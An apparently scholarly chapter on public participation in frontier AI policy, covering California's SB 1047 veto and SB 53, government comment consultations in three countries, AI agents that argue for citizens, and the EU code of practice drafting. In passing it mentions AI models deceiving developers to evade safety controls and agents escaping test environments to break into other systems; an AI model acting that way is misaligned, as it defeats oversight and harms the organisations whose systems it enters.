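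In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he also praised other laws for addressing "specific, known risks" and federal guidance for addressing "demonstrable" ones. The risk of a catastrophe is hard to demonstrate in advance, as it was with BSE in 1989. A governor who insists on demonstrated risks may therefore end up waiting for the catastrophe, unless he counts laboratory tests and forecasts as evidence.

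### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Reassurance about the danger probably did not cause the veto. If LeCun had persuaded Newsom, the governor would probably have called the risk remote, as British ministers did with BSE. He might have hidden his real view, since sounding complacent about weapons is bad politics. But he also set up a group to study the problem and signed a law the following year. He didn't have to do either if he thought the danger was imaginary.

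Expert warnings about the downsides of regulation are a more plausible influence on the veto. On 17 September, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, Newsom said he worried the bill would have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. That was Li's main argument, and twelve days later he put her in charge of finding an alternative. But the business lobby was making the same argument, so he could have learned it from either, or have chosen Li because she already agreed with him.

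The industry lobbied hard against the bill. *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) and *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* (2024), by the law professor Lawrence Lessig, both describe the campaign. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on the power of a "deep pocketed" industry. Her group had just lost and had no inside knowledge of the decision, so this is a reasonable suspicion rather than evidence. Newsom did not side with technology companies on everything. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) lists 17 AI bills that he signed that month, on matters such as deepfakes and watermarks, though none could have stopped a company from releasing its best model.

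Economic worries are plain in the veto message, which mentions near the start that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A summary of opponents' case on Publicnow put employment in one AI-related sector at 111,259 people, who paid about $1.86 billion in state income tax in 2023. These figures show the sector's size, not how much of it the bill would have driven away. Wiener argued that companies had little to gain by leaving, because the bill would have applied to any firm that served Californians, wherever it was based.

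Newsom signed SB 53 even though, like SB 1047, it relies on a computing threshold and ignores where a company deploys its models. Those were the two criticisms of SB 1047 to which he had given the most space, so they cannot have been decisive on their own. SB 53 leaves out the ban on risky releases, the audits and most of the potential cost to companies. The most likely explanation is that Newsom thought the danger was real but SB 1047 was too expensive for an industry he wanted to keep, and that both lobbyists and experts encouraged him to think so.

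### The working group

Besides Li, Newsom chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. He asked the group for the kind of analysis he thought the bill lacked. Putting an opponent of SB 1047 in charge made the group look less than neutral, but it might also have made its conclusions more persuasive to other opponents.

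The three leads and about twenty other scholars released a draft on 18 March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers, almost all from universities and research institutes, fairly represented the experts' dispute over SB 1047. They included supporters of the bill, such as Bengio and Lessig, and the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who had echoed Li's criticisms, according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. The public could comment through an online form for three weeks.

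The final version came out on 17 June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Its chapter on the feedback separates requests for clarification from substantive criticisms and suggestions for further work, then lists the changes. This fulfils the promise that IAP2 attaches to consultation.

In one important change, the final text strengthened its warnings by stating that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since the March draft. This statement was based on what AI companies had reported about their own new models, so the change probably resulted more from three months of technical progress than from the comments.

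Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill. They summed up their approach as "trust but verify" and made these main recommendations:

- Developers should publish information about their safety practices, their tests before release and the effects of their models.
- The law should protect whistleblowers, and outside evaluators who test models in good faith.
- Developers should have to report serious incidents, and users should be able to.
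- Policymakers should be able to revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers, including what the thresholds measure.

They also answered Newsom's demand for empirical evidence in a way that made a new law easier to justify. They noted that evidence in medicine often means randomised trials, but that the science of testing AI is too immature for so strict a standard. They proposed accepting simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make models misbehave as evidence, along with harms that had already happened. One of their comparisons was with tobacco companies, which knew more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public.

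The recommendations set no limit on how much risk a developer may take. Bommasani and colleagues called for a balance between benefits and "material risks", and left politicians to decide where it lies. This was proper for a group of experts, but it meant that the discussion no longer addressed the central question of SB 1047, which was when a model is too dangerous to release.

### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

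The Senate passed Wiener's new bill 37–0 when it dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added safety disclosure requirements in July 2025, after the report came out. The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ calculations, at a cost above $100 million | Those training a model with over 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
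| Harm in question | Mass casualties, or in some cases $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Describes the company's own approach, which it must then follow |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; the company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
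| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the company describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the computing cost of training, then 30%, if a violation causes harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
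| Changes to the thresholds | A state agency, with the board's approval | The legislature, on a state department's advice |
| Checks on customers of large data centres | Required | None |

For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but they can apply before anybody is in danger, for example when a company fails to publish its plan.

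The definition of an incident changed as much as the deadline. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report the theft of a model if it made a critical harm more likely. Under SB 53, developers have to report a theft only once it has led to death or injury, by which time the thief could have had the model for months. But SB 53 requires a report even if no one is hurt when a model deceives its developer to get round safety controls and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 would have covered such cases too, under broader wording about models acting on their own and controls failing. SB 53 also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally.

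A company's plan under SB 53 must describe the thresholds at which it considers a model potentially catastrophic, but the law doesn't set them. A company could choose lax thresholds and still comply with the law by following them. Publishing the plans may still help, since journalists, researchers and competitors can compare them and ask why one company tolerates more risk than another.

### The report's influence on SB 53

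In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom called the report "a roadmap" and wrote that the law built on it. The law's findings credit the working group with sound principles, and much of their wording closely follows the report's. In a joint statement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law as a move towards "trust but verify" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

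A signing message has no legal force, and a governor who has commissioned a report has good reason to say he followed it. Several provisions that match the report were already in SB 1047, including published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The AI company Anthropic, which supported SB 53, wrote that the law would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. The report's main contribution may have been to identify which parts of SB 1047 the governor's own experts would endorse.

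Legislators did not follow all of the working group's advice. In July, the Assembly's privacy committee added a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)). Wiener's amendments removed it in September. The committee's second analysis lists this among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. Bommasani and colleagues had also cautioned against using a company's size to decide whether the law should cover it, because small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build powerful models. The amendments nevertheless raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

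Anthropic cited the report's phrase "trust but verify" in support of the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations cited its passage on company size against the bill. The opponents' objection had some force, but the working group had also supported audits, and those were dropped. Verification now depends mostly on whistleblowers and on outside assessors whom the companies choose to invite. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires annual independent audits of large developers.

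### Delay and its effects

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed binding duties on developers by about a year, and companies released several generations of more capable models in the meantime. Under the bill, auditors would have begun work in 2026. The expert working group didn't cause this delay, since it began only after the veto. If Newsom had vetoed the bill without seeking advice, Wiener would have had to guess what the governor might accept, and a second veto would have been quite likely.

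The group slowed legislation slightly in 2025, by about six months. Wiener's bill had no safety disclosures until the group's report appeared, presumably because a bill that ignored the governor's experts would have been pointless. But the report also helped supporters. It was written partly by opponents of SB 1047 and accepted that the danger was serious enough to justify legislation, which made the subject much harder to dismiss in Sacramento as science fiction.

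There is little sign of the crowding out that occurred with BSE, since legislators held hearings and the committee's staff checked the bill against the report line by line. The law itself may pose the greater danger. It requires only that the developer publish a summary of its own assessment, but Californians who hear that their state regulates frontier AI may assume that somebody checks whether a model is safe before its release. That would be the false sense of security Newsom warned about in 2024.

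### Public influence on the two bills

Elected politicians set the questions, which is the first of the five tests of influence. Wiener asked when a developer should be forbidden to release a model, and Newsom asked the working group for workable guardrails. The group interpreted his request as excluding jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, two of the subjects that worry the public most.

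Participants could read the bills, the committee's analyses and the draft report, but not the companies' internal test results. SB 53 improves on this by making large developers publish their plans and summaries of their assessments. The public will not see assessments of models that companies use only internally, because companies submit those to the state in confidence.

Unions, parents' organisations, youth groups and businesses registered their views with the legislature before it voted. The committee's final hearing was less useful because the amendments that removed the audits were dated 5 September 2025, only six days earlier. Committee staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, so people who had supported the bill with audits may have been on record as supporting it without them.

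Newsom had to give the Senate reasons for his veto because the state constitution provides for veto messages. Nobody had to answer the public directly, though the working group chose to summarise the feedback it received. Elsewhere, the group's report covers the public mainly through survey results. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 poll in which 48% of Californians were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. They suggest that well-designed policies can "assuage the concerns" of the most worried, but do not propose asking those people how much risk they would accept.

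California's legislature can override a veto by a two-thirds vote, but it has not done so in more than forty years and did not try with SB 1047. That bill would have let the attorney general ask a judge to stop a dangerous release. SB 53 gives no one in the state a comparable power. It overrides any local rule made since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a California city could not apply its own version of Cambridge's 1977 ordinance to a frontier AI company.

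## Government calls for comment in the United States, Australia and Colombia

In a typical public consultation on AI, an agency publishes a proposal or a list of questions, people reply by a deadline, and officials read the replies before deciding. A conscientious agency then explains what it changed, as California's working group did in 2025.

American agencies have stronger duties to commenters when they make binding rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and consider them before it issues the final version. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored an important objection. An agency that only wants information for a report or a strategy has none of these duties, and commenters have no grounds to sue if it leaves their comments unread. Both American consultations described below, from 2024 and 2025,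 were requests for information of this kind.

Even comments on binding rules often change little. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a comment, they made no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. Still, when an agency cites a comment but leaves the text unchanged, the commenter has received reasons and can challenge them.

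### Three consultations

Aaronson and Moreno compared one consultation on AI in each of three countries. They asked how each government reached people, what background material it gave them, who replied, and whether it showed that it had used the replies. They chose governments that publish the comments they receive, so the comparison probably leaves out some of the most secretive governments.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
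|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models with published weights | National AI roadmap |
| Closing date | 4 August 2023 | 27 March 2024 | 6 February 2024 |
| Time allowed | Nine weeks | About five weeks | Nine days |
| Comments | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 36% of the 447 published | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 58% |
| Government's next document | Interim response, after five months | Report to the president, after four months | Final roadmap, after six days |

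The American total is about one comment for every million people. The small number of replies matters less than who sent them, which in all three countries was mostly people who already followed AI policy or had a stake in it. Aaronson and Moreno criticize the three governments because less than 1% of the population replied, but this is an odd measure, since a million volunteers may represent a country less well than a well-drawn sample of 1,000 people.

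Colombia's science ministry gave the public little chance to comment on its draft roadmap. It released the draft two days before the consultation opened but did not attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry said the comments had improved the final version, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. When they asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. Six days was enough time for officials to read 73 comments, but without a list of changes their account is hard to check.

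Australia made more effort to involve the public. Its industry department published a discussion paper and held roundtables and an online town hall, which 345 people attended. In its interim response, the government linked its plans to what people had told it. For example, some submitters had asked for specialist oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards.

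Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless gave all three governments the same rating on an expanded version of the IAP2 spectrum of participation. They found that each had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been "responsive", because none had really changed its policy. This seems harsh on Australia, which did something commenters had requested and told them so. But Aaronson and Moreno's disappointment is understandable, since the clearest result of asking the public was another panel of experts, which finished its work in September 2024.

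### The American request on open-weight models

The American consultation dealt most directly with advanced AI risk. A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Publishing them produces the kind of open model that Li defended in the dispute over SB 1047. Users can run such a model privately, but they can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back.

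In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the president, to consult the public on AI models with widely available weights and report to him. NTIA published its request for comment in the Federal Register as *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), with 52 questions, counting sub-questions. Aaronson (2025) found in *Talking to a Brick Wall* that most people answered only one or two of them and that some seemed confused. Of the 241 individuals who replied, 81 were anonymous. Most individuals supported open models, although many also mentioned risks.

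In July, NTIA published its conclusions in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks became serious enough.

Aaronson complains that the agency gave no details of the public's response. She tried to ask the staff why, but they cancelled the meeting two days beforehand. Her criticism goes too far, because the report's endnotes quote many commenters by name. One note quotes at least 15, including Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the consumer group Public Knowledge. Her complaint is fairer when applied to individuals. The notes mainly quote organisations and academics, and citizens who wrote in could not learn from the report how many others shared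 their view.

The agency also explained why it set aside the most extreme risk, humans losing control of powerful AI systems, which was the main subject of a comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024). In an endnote to its report, the agency called this risk "as-yet speculative" because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks on their own, and said the report therefore could not usefully discuss it further.

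That described the agents of July 2024 reasonably well, but was out of date within about two years. By 2026 groups of AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems. The agency had foreseen the general problem, warning that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models and could no longer withdraw them. It proposed continuous monitoring but acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity for much of this. Six months after the report, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

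### Whether agreement shows influence

Most individual commenters wanted developers to remain free to publish weights, and the agency recommended leaving them free for the time being. The agency wrote that its findings were "based in large part on this feedback", which included two public events with experts as well as the comments, so the experts may also have influenced the recommendation.

But agreement is evidence of influence only if the agency would have been less likely to reach the same conclusion without the comments. When Alan Davidson, the head of the agency, announced the consultation in December 2023, he said it would lead to recommendations for getting the most value from open-source AI while minimising the harms. Restricting open weights was probably never his preferred option. Suppose that officials who ignored the comments would have recommended openness 80% of the time,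 and officials who took them seriously 95% of the time. If both kinds of official were equally likely at the outset, a recommendation of openness would raise the probability that they took the comments seriously from 50% to only 54%.

The best available sign that comments influenced the report is its use of marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. A week before the deadline, Davidson said the agency had already learned the importance of marginal risk, and the report cited the commenters who had recommended this approach. A change between a draft and the final version would be better evidence, but the agency published no draft.

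The agency's method made restrictions harder to justify because it compared future open models partly with the open models already in circulation. Each release in a series could pass this test by being only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger grew a great deal. The agency did caution that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another. Some of those who recommended the method, such as Meta, had an interest in it because they published open models, but academics and civil society groups without that interest also recommended it.

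The commenters also may not have represented the public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47% opposed it and 30% did not know. The question mentioned biological weapons, which may have increased the opposition, though it also included the case for openness. If the agency had simply counted comments, it would have followed a group whose views may have been nearly the opposite of the public's.

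### The AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on a new national AI strategy, with a deadline of 15 March. It received about 10,000. More than 9,000 came from individuals and 755 from organisations, according to an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) found that companies broadly favoured American leadership and light regulation, though they disagreed among themselves, while civil society groups emphasised reducing risks and holding developers accountable.

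The AI Action Plan came out on 23 July. IAPP compared it with the organisations' comments and found that it took up several common requests, including AI education, more energy for data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. The plan also prioritised issues that few organisations had raised, such as "woke AI". It left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, all of which many organisations had requested. The plan did not mention copyright, although nearly all the individual commenters had written about it.

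Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, used software to identify the topics in the comments and in the plan. Individuals were most concerned about AI's effects on people's lives, and other groups about its development. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns. This is a useful check on IAPP's reading, but it only measures which subjects people discussed. A company that wants fewer safety rules may discuss the same subjects as a charity that wants more. The analysis also doesn't establish that companies' comments influenced the plan. Trump's order had already made American "dominance" in AI the goal, so the plan might have looked much the same if no company had commented.

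The plan addressed catastrophic risk by calling for the government to test frontier models for national security dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, and for federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It also supported research into how AI systems work and how to control them. But it did not limit the risk a developer may take or require models to pass a test before release. The plan was also advisory. Trump signed three executive orders with it that do bind federal agencies, but their subjects were "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports.

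### Information or votes

Officials can defend themselves by pointing out that comments are a source of information and were never meant to be votes. On this view, one engineer who finds a mistake in the agency's reasoning should count for more than 9,000 people who sign the same text. Former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency took a similar position in a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, saying they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Commenters are also self-selected, and campaigns can produce thousands of letters. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical comments objecting to copyright exemptions for AI companies, one apparently from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small business owner.

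This is a good defence on factual questions, such as how easily users can remove a model's safeguards, because repeating a claim does not make it more likely to be true. It doesn't justify ignoring public opinion about how much danger to accept, which data cannot settle. Counting comments would not settle it either, because the people who comment are not representative of the public. But officials who set aside the public's values as uninformative must still rely on someone's values, probably their own or those of the people they meet most often.

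Critics reply that treating comments as information favours organised interests, which have the resources to supply it. Some of the research on federal rules supports them. Early studies found little evidence that businesses had more influence than other commenters, but later studies with more data found that they did. The later studies also found that mass campaigns had little measurable effect.

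Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, then removed those under two pages, duplicates and some other files. Businesses wrote 709 of the remaining 2,664, more than any other group. But for comments of the same length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses. Companies therefore do not seem to be using the citations in their comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence.

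That doesn't show that companies have less influence. A company's most persuasive information may be about its own unreleased model, for which there is nothing to cite, and companies can also lobby officials in private. Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment affected a decision. They also excluded short comments, most of which came from individuals, and so left out most of the public. That was sensible for a study of evidence, but officials who filtered comments this way would hardly hear from ordinary people.

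The other common criticism is that unanswered comments reduce trust. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that, on average, only 32% of people in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The figure could be low because governments ignore people, or because people distrust government for other reasons. People may also be judging their governments accurately. A government that invites comments and then ignores them takes up people's time and gives them another reason to be annoyed.

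### AI tools for reading comments

An agency that receives hundreds of thousands of comments cannot easily answer them all. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that AI should group comments by the issue they raise and help record how the agency dealt with each objection. Form letters would count as a sign of how many people care about an issue, but not as independent technical evidence. The agency would also check for near-duplicates that one organisation had generated with AI. Discounting repeated comments as evidence is sound in principle, for the same reason that Goldman discounts blind followers.

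The software may miss an important comment. When Tran and colleagues used an AI model to find the sentences in which commenters cited a source, it missed about 10% of them, and about 18% of those it returned were wrong. Such errors do little harm to a statistical study. But an objection raised by only one person may not fit into any group, and officials would not know they had missed it. Publishing a list of the objections found and giving people time to report omissions would catch some of these mistakes.

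Other tools help people find common ground. The Habermas Machine drafts group statements from participants' opinions and criticisms, and participants often prefer its drafts to those of human mediators. People still have to supply every opinion during the process.

### Agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that each interview a person about a policy question and then argue on that person's behalf in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the policy and revises it during the discussion. The study is mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind.

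The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people on how to govern large groups of AI agents. The agents agreed at the earliest opportunity every time, presumably because a vaguely worded policy is easy to accept. So the researchers gave them something harder to agree on, a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. They measured each simulated person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10% and the group settles on 25% each, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20, so the two budgets are 80% alike.

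In 5,947 of these discussions, agents had more influence if their instructions were to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Agents that spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude also had more influence. None of these factors is related to the merits of a person's view, so someone who learned to write pushy instructions, or could afford a better model, would get more of what she wanted.

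In the last experiment, 746 American participants each tried three methods. On average, they rated joining the discussion themselves 7.6 out of ten, sending an agent 6.9, and telling a single AI system their views and letting it write the policy 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and taking part in person, based on a questionnaire about each method. When participants compared the three methods directly, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. Participants rated sending an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves, though one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

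These results are encouraging, but even when participants spoke for themselves, the other four speakers were AI agents playing invented characters. No real decision depended on the outcome, and people may judge an agent more strictly when they have something to lose. AI companies would also benefit if agents became an accepted substitute for public meetings, which are slower and more awkward for them. Anthis and colleagues themselves say that agents should amplify human input, not replace it.

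The opinion of an invented, simulated person is a prediction of what somebody might say, so a government that relied on it would not have consulted anyone. An agent that has interviewed a real person is more like a lawyer, and sending one can count as participation if the person can read, correct and withdraw what it said. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also discuss confidential information that companies and governments cannot share with the public. This might let a citizen's agent see a developer's internal test results, but the citizen could not see them herself, so she could not tell whether the agent had reached the same conclusion she would have.

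### How the consultations did on the five tests

The governments set all the questions. Commenters could raise other matters, as MIRI did, but the agencies could treat these as outside their remit.

Participants saw the background papers but not the developers' internal evidence on the most capable models. They could not always see each other's arguments either. Three days after the deadline for comments on the Action Plan, IAPP reported that more than 8,700 had been submitted and none were on the official website.

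The consultations did best on timing, since each government took comments before it issued its final document. But people could comment only once, on a draft or a list of questions. The European Union, by contrast, let participants respond to successive drafts of its code of practice for AI developers.

The US government did not have to answer commenters in either case. NTIA answered some of them in its endnotes, and the Action Plan omitted the subject that nearly all the individual commenters had raised. Australia's interim response shows that a government can answer commenters better if it chooses to.

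The commenters' only power was to persuade officials. People who comment on a binding American rule can also ask a court to review whether the agency considered their objections, and the agency's officials know this when they read the comments.

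## The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models

The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI adds detail to part of the AI Act, an EU law in force since 1 August 2024. The code went through three drafts, and outsiders could comment on each.

The Act puts extra duties on providers, its term for companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, if their models carry "systemic risk". This mainly means a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of today's most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

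The Act leaves it to the code to explain in detail how to test a model for dangerous abilities, who should do the testing and how much risk is too much. The AI Office was responsible for getting the code written. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it is complying with the Act.

### How the drafting worked

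On 30 July 2024 the AI Office invited AI companies, other businesses, civil society groups, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to apply by 25 August. The invitation had no category for ordinary residents. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first meeting, held online on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

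Thirteen independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The AI Office chose them partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had defended California's SB 1047 that summer, and Rishi Bommasani, who later helped to write California's report. Three members of the European Parliament asked how the Commission was choosing the chairs, but Euronews (2024) reported on the day of the first meeting that the members had not yet received an answer.

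In each round the chairs published a draft, took questions at working group meetings, met the providers separately and invited written comments. The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. Participants had two weeks to reply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), and they sent 354 comments. The second draft, 66 pages long, came out on 19 December with comments due by 15 January, so a small charity that wanted to comment had to find time over Christmas. The second draft received 336 comments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft came out on 11 March, about three weeks late, and participants had until 30 March to comment.

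The Commission had planned to publish the final code by 2 May 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of ‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’* describes widespread criticism and intense lobbying by large technology companies in the weeks before that date. The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the Act's duties on providers took effect.

### Three provisions on serious risk

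The second draft contains boxes in which the chairs explain what they changed and who asked for it, so readers can trace some of the comments' effects.

| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required | Required in two situations | Required, with two exceptions |
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Six listed | Five | Four |
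| What the public can read | Reports on each model | Redacted reports, or the "model cards" that companies already publish | Summaries |

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes the first draft's requirement for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". Providers told the chairs that there were too few qualified evaluators, that outside testing might be unnecessary and onerous, and that they could end up needing permission to release a model. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted it stricter.

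The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) sets out the chairs' compromise. A provider would need outside evaluators only if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own tests. It could also reject the evaluators' conclusions, as long as it recorded the disagreement.

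The first condition was seriously flawed because the evidence that outside testing was unnecessary would usually come from the provider's own tests. The condition also favoured any model that was no worse than a dangerous one already on sale, as did the American agency's test of marginal risk.

The third draft moved back towards the critics. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves. Industry groups still called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The final text, published in July, makes outside evaluation the normal requirement, so providers lost some of the considerable gains they had made in the second draft. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, which apply when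 the provider has already proven the model comparably safe or cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must get adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The list of risks shrank from six to four as the code was drafted. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* gives the original six as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of AI to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft treated automated research as part of loss of control. Discrimination was also gone by the final version, which left the four risks that the talk *The EU Code of Practice* lists as compulsory. The Ada Lovelace Institute had complained that the third draft narrowed the range of risks.

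In the second draft, the chairs explained that they had looked for risks that international guidance already recognised and that a developer could assess. Discrimination had met both criteria in December, so it was probably removed because of the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker models can also discriminate illegally. The change did little harm to the code's coverage of advanced AI risk, because weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control stayed in every version. It mattered more to people worried about everyday harms. The misuse of personal data, one of the British public's top three concerns about AI, was never on the compulsory list.

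The changes to the transparency requirements favored the companies. Each provider has to write a Model Report with its test results and its reasons for releasing the model. Providers complained that publishing these reports was too burdensome and went beyond what the Act required, so the second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information where disclosure would harm the company far more than it would benefit society. That draft also suggested checks on compliance, such as whether a company published its report within five days of the release, but the third draft dropped all of them. The final text requires summaries with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The article still describes this as a significant improvement on existing practice, since several companies had published no safety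 framework.

Redactions for commercial reasons also make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding anything for the sake of safety.

### The dispute over access

On 30 April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published a report accusing big technology companies of weakening the code. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, quotes their claim that the companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission objecting to the code.

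Corporate Europe Observatory then joined a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. According to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025), the complaint alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. At the end of June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the text was being settled.

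The providers' workshops were the most visible difference in treatment. The European Commission had announced them openly and explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that it was holding them because the providers are the code's main addressees. Discussions followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, and the AI Office promised high-level minutes to all participants. In March 2025 the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that build on other companies' models.

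The chairs listed the "expertise and experience of providers" among what had informed their drafts. The argument for using it is that the companies that must comply have information the drafters need, such as how long a thorough test takes or which records a company already keeps. Without that information, the drafters could write rules that are impossible to follow, or rules that are easy to follow but don't make anyone safer.

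This is a good reason to question the companies, but a weaker reason to do so in private. Whether there are too few qualified evaluators is a factual question that evaluators could have helped answer. Whether outside testing is too onerous depends partly on how much a company should have to do to protect other people, and companies have no special expertise on that. The minutes also left out names, which made the claims harder to check. A charity could learn that a provider had called a test impractical, but not whether that provider was already running it.

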